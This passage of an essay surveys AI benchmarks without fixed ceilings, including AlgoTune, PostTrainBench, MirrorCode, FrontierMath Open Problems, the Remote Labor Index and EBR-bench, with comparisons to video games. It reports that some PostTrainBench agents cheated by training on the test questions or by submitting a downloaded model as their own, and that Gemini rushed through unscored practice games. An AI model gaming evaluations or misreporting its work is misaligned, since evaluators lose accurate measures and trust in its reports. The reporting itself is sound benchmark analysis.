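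Easy requests also hide differences between models. Suppose two models do equally well on 90% of requests, and users prefer the better model's answer 80% of the time on the rest. The better model wins 53% of the votes overall, a lead of only 21 Elo points. On the hard requests alone, its lead would be about 240 points.

The best-known criticism is that developers can test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had done this, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating error of ten points, the luckiest will look about 20 points better than it is. Diablo III's players similarly opened one rift after another to find an easy one. Meta's highly ranked entry was also a version tuned for conversation, not the one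 it released for download.

Votes can show which model people like using, and game studios measure much the same thing when they check whether players return. Votes are useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but much less useful for deciding whether a model can do dangerous or highly technical work, where a pleasant answer may be wrong.

### Optimisation without a known maximum

An optimisation test scores how good a result is, so its designers don't have to decide in advance what counts as finished. Press and colleagues introduced AlgoTune in 2025 with 154 numerical tasks. For each task, a model has to write a program that gives correct answers faster than a reference program built on standard software libraries, and the model's score depends on the speed-up. Burnham lists AlgoTune among the tests on which there is no reason to stop at the human baseline.

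The average speed-up in AlgoTune's original experiments was 1.72x, mostly from fairly superficial changes. When Dong and colleagues re-scored AlgoTune, the leading models were still hard to separate, so a benchmark with no known maximum score doesn't necessarily distinguish well between models.

A speed-up also has a limit, even if nobody knows what it is. A program has to read its input, so if reading takes 2% of the reference program's time, no program can be more than 50 times as fast.

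AlgoTune averages its results with the harmonic mean, which also limits the score because it gives more weight to the tasks with the smallest speed-ups. Suppose a model makes half the programs 100 times as fast and can't improve the other half. Its score is 1.98, and even an infinite speed-up on the first half would raise it only to 2. This method prevents one very large speed-up from dominating the score, but it also means that tasks nobody can improve limit how high the score can go.

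PostTrainBench applies the same idea to AI research. An agent gets a small language model that has had only its initial training, and has ten hours on one powerful graphics chip to train it further to do well on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The human baseline is 51.1%, the average score of the original developers' finished versions of these models. According to the caption to Burnham's chart, there is no reason for scores to stop there.

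PostTrainBench's score is an average of percentages, so it can't exceed 100%. Small models with ten hours of training will probably stop well below that, but the exact ceiling is unknown. In the benchmark's 2026 paper, the best agent averaged 23.2%, which left plenty of room for improvement. However, agents had already beaten the developers' official versions of the models in some narrow cases. One agent raised a small model's score on a test of using software tools to 89%, compared with 67% for the official version.

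The paper also reports that some agents cheated by training the small model on the test questions, and others by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. This is a serious problem for a test with no answer key. An unusually high score could come from either a discovery or a trick, so reviewers have to check how the agent got its best results.

Optimisation tests do fairly well on the other criteria. A faster program or a better-trained model is useful in itself, and a computer can measure the result cheaply. Scores from different years are comparable if the maintainer keeps the same hardware and software, since a newer processor might speed up one program more than another. But once somebody publishes a very fast solution, later models can learn it from their training data, much as players follow a published walkthrough.

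Greater Rifts are partly comparable to these evaluations, because a player can always try for a higher level or a faster time. But Blizzard's formula made each level harder by a known amount. In optimisation, equal gains in score can represent very unequal gains in ability, because the first doubling of speed might take one simple change, while the next might need an algorithm that nobody has invented.

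### Programs of increasing size

MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The task can grow very large. The model gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input.

To pass, the new program has to produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The model never sees about a third of these tests, so it can't pass by storing the right answers. Epoch AI also removes the original program before scoring, because a model could otherwise submit software that ran it. As a further check, researchers told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

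Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, wanted tasks he could keep making harder. The targets could range from ten-line utilities to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. But Adamczewski said on the podcast that models mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was finished. They could rebuild a document converter of about 16,000 lines, a job he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. They had not yet managed to rebuild the hardest targets, which had around 100,000 lines.

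*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April under a title stating that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the full benchmark came out in June, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. MirrorCode was therefore more than half solved at launch, but it could still distinguish between models.

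Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page describes one of the largest successes, in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they failed under the strict rule. Epoch AI reasonably treats them as nearly perfect, but a pass-or-fail rule can hide almost complete success on a large task.

The maintainers think the same job would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated, models would take about 13 months to get from the lower estimate to the upper one. Counting lines of code is easier than estimating time, but a short program can be harder to rebuild than a long one.

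Since the launch, Epoch AI has left the small programs out of its regular leaderboard and used only the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. Models get up to ten billion tokens per attempt. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved. The leaderboard's scores aren't comparable with those in the paper, which included the small programs and mostly allowed a tenth as many tokens. Similarly, Mythic+ levels from before Blizzard compressed them aren't comparable with later ones.

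Larger programs could keep the test useful for much longer, but they would make it slow and expensive to run. A program of ten million lines is about 625 times as large as gotree. If time and cost rose in proportion to size, one attempt would take about a year and cost $157,000. Models would need to work much faster for the result to arrive while people were still interested in the model. One attempt at an existing task already cost $2,600 and took 19 days, which exceeds the leaderboard's seven-day limit.

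Making the program larger changes a MirrorCode task more than extra health changes a monster in a Greater Rift, because a large program needs an overall design. But a model can check its work against the original program piece by piece and keep working until its budget runs out. Adamczewski thinks this precise feedback helps explain why models do so well. Most software projects have no finished copy to imitate, so a high score shows only that a model can build well-specified software.

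Contamination is another possible weakness, because the target programs are open source and models have probably seen the code of many of them in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no signs of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, though it may have raised the scores. Three private programs provide some further protection.

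### Unsolved problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses only problems with no known answer. Epoch AI asks mathematicians for problems that people have seriously tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each comes with a custom program called a verifier. The problems range from "moderately interesting" to those whose solution would be a breakthrough that most mathematicians would want to hear about.

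One of them concerns polynomials, which are sums of powers of x such as 1 + 2x + 3x². The square of a polynomial usually has more terms than the polynomial itself, but sometimes terms cancel. Epoch AI's *Dense Polynomials Whose Squares Are Sparse* asks for a polynomial that includes every power of x up to the highest, n, but whose square has fewer than √n terms. If n is 10,000, the square could have as many as 20,001 terms but must have fewer than 100. Nobody knows whether such a polynomial exists, but the verifier could easily check one by squaring it and counting the terms.

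The list had 50 problems at the end of July 2026, according to the change log on Epoch AI's page. By early December, AI had contributed to solving at least seven problems that had appeared on it.

| Problem | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| A Ramsey-style question about hypergraphs | GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, and other models followed |
| The absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | A researcher proved a result mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro |
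| The inverse Galois problem for the group M₂₃ | Researchers solved it together with AI |
| A Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Three people and Claude found one |
| The core in committee elections | Three researchers solved it with GPT-6 Astra |
| Elliptic curves of large rank | AI-assisted searches broke the record |
| The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions | An internal OpenAI model disproved it |

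Epoch AI may not count all seven. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the hypergraph problem was the first that AI solved, but Epoch AI later removed it from the list because it wasn't notable enough. Epoch AI's rules count a record-breaking problem as solved when someone first beats the record. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude did this for elliptic curves in September. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) dates the disproof of the Poincaré conjecture to 4 December.

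Solving one previously unsolved problem is enough to show that AI can do something new. Contamination can't explain the success because there was no existing solution to copy, although the model may have combined known methods. If the problem has an exact verifier, a lucky guess is also practically impossible.

The same successes are a poor way to rank models, partly because Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it. A later model that could also solve it gets no credit, so Epoch AI doesn't publish a percentage score for each model. In World of Warcraft, by contrast, other guilds can still fight a raid boss after the first guild beats it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) makes a related point that Go players can keep competing with each other however strong machines become, whereas a proved theorem stays proved.

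The ranking problem is worse when models solve only a few problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a related benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models get one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. If Astra and one of those models were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would solve both about a quarter of the time. The two proofs are remarkable, but they are weak evidence that Astra is better than that model.

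The results depend heavily on luck and spending. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the problems, but it solved one of them in only two of four attempts and each of the others in only one of three. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

The total number of solvable problems is unknown too. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems on its Open Problems list have no solution that its verifiers could accept, so the highest possible score on a list of 50 could be anywhere from 30 to 45. The committee problem turned out to have no such solution. In *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Epoch AI had asked for an example of a certain type of election, and the researchers proved that none exists. The raid boss C'Thun was also mathematically impossible to beat, but Blizzard could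 weaken it, whereas nobody can make an unsolvable math problem solvable.

Dividing credit between people and AI is also difficult. One of the researchers who solved the M₂₃ problem said it would be practically impossible to sharply separate the human contributions from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases. The label is more accurate than crediting only one of them, but a mathematician who guides a model well may get more from it than a better model would produce alone.

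A fixed list still shows how many problems AI fails to solve, which a company's announcements usually don't. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the company's model had tried about 4,000, a rate of about 9%. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Differences in the choice of problems could account for much of the gap, so Epoch AI's fixed list is a better basis for following progress. However, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website in June, which makes the list less useful.

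The list also covers only part of mathematics. Because a computer has to check the answers, most problems ask for a specific object or algorithm rather than a general proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who helped choose the problems, predicts in the editors' Epoch AI commentary that a number of easy problems will be solved, followed by a lull. A lull could mean that AI progress has slowed, or only that the remaining problems are much harder or impossible.

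The evaluation takes considerable work and money, but some of both comes from people who want the answers anyway. Mathematicians have to choose each problem and write its verifier, and Epoch AI has removed at least three problems because of doubts about their verifiers. Epoch AI covers part of the cost by selling access to the verifiers, which only OpenAI had bought by September. A developer with a verifier can test thousands of attempts privately. This does no harm in a demonstration, since a correct solution is still correct, but it would give the developer an unfair advantage in a ranking.

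### Paid work judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as design, animation and data work, that clients have already paid people to do. The agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human judges then compare its work with the version the client accepted and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work too.

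The best agent scored 2.5% at first. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, the standard error of 41.3% is about three points, so the new model is clearly ahead of the other two. The scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra are too close to show which is better.

This progress looks slow compared with many benchmarks largely because the starting score was low. If the logarithm of the odds of success keeps rising at its average pace since October 2025, the best score will reach 90% about ten months after the latest result. Going from 10% to 90% would then take about 17 months in total. By the same rough method, FrontierMath took 15 months and Humanity's Last Exam would take 28. AI systems may therefore take no longer to master realistic work than to master a hard exam.

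The index still has a ceiling, because an agent can't have more than all 240 projects accepted. The real ceiling may be lower, since judges might also reject some work from a second competent freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate Elo ratings by asking judges which of two agents' outputs is better. These ratings could keep rising after judges accept most of the projects, as long as the judges can still see a difference between the outputs.

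Judging is likely to get harder as the agents improve. Burnham said on the podcast that failures had so far been dramatic. One agent asked to draw the Superman logo, for example, submitted an unrecognisable blob. Failures like that are easy to reject, but choosing between two professional-looking animations takes more time and expertise. If three judges each spend half an hour on every project, testing one model takes 360 hours of judging.

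The index's main strength is that it measures work people care about. A high score would still not mean AI could replace freelancers, who also have to find clients and handle unclear or changing requests. Developers may also train their models on similar projects, which would be useful if it improved the models' work generally.

The index's projects are fixed, like the bosses of a raid, so none of the endless modes in games matches it closely. An index that kept adding new freelance projects would be more like Oblivion, where enemies level up with the player. Clients would probably stop paying people for jobs that AI could do cheaply, so the next version of the test would have harder ones. The success rate might then stay at 40% while AI improved greatly, and the maintainer would have to keep running old models on the new projects to measure that improvement.

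### Can models improve with practice?

Game content stops being challenging partly because players learn. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether models learn in the same way. In EBR-bench, a model plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based adventure game, 10 or 30 times in a row. It has the rulebook and a database of cards, and can take notes between games. Only the last 20% of its games count, so it can experiment in the earlier ones without penalty.

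An experienced human player completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored far lower and showed no clear improvement over 30 games. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started at a higher level.

The records suggest why. The number of cards left in a player's deck determines how long each day in the game lasts, and obstacles keep removing cards. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and plays around 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards per round and played fewer than eight rounds a day, closer to the 5.3 expected from random play. They also tried few kinds of deck, although a strong deck might allow twice the score of a weak one. Gemini ended four of its practice games as quickly as possible to reach the games that counted toward its score.

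Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide, which raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives. It later wrote a better guide with step-by-step instructions, which had a larger effect. The models could apply some good advice but did not work it out for themselves. By contrast, APES, the guild that had practised old raids for years before World of Warcraft Classic, had learned a great deal from repetition.

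The human score comes from one experienced player, and Epoch AI's rough guess is that a beginner would complete zero to eight objectives. Different software or several agents working together might help the models, although a few informal experiments produced no significant improvement. Results from one game can't show whether models learn from practice at other kinds of work.

EBR-bench has a top score of 21, but unusually, it measures improvement during the test, which could keep it informative after models get better at ordinary questions. It could also fail in a new way if developers trained their models on Earthborne Rangers. Models that completed 20 objectives in their first game would have almost no room left to improve, so a model that learns quickly would look the same as one that does not learn at all, and Epoch AI would need another unfamiliar game.
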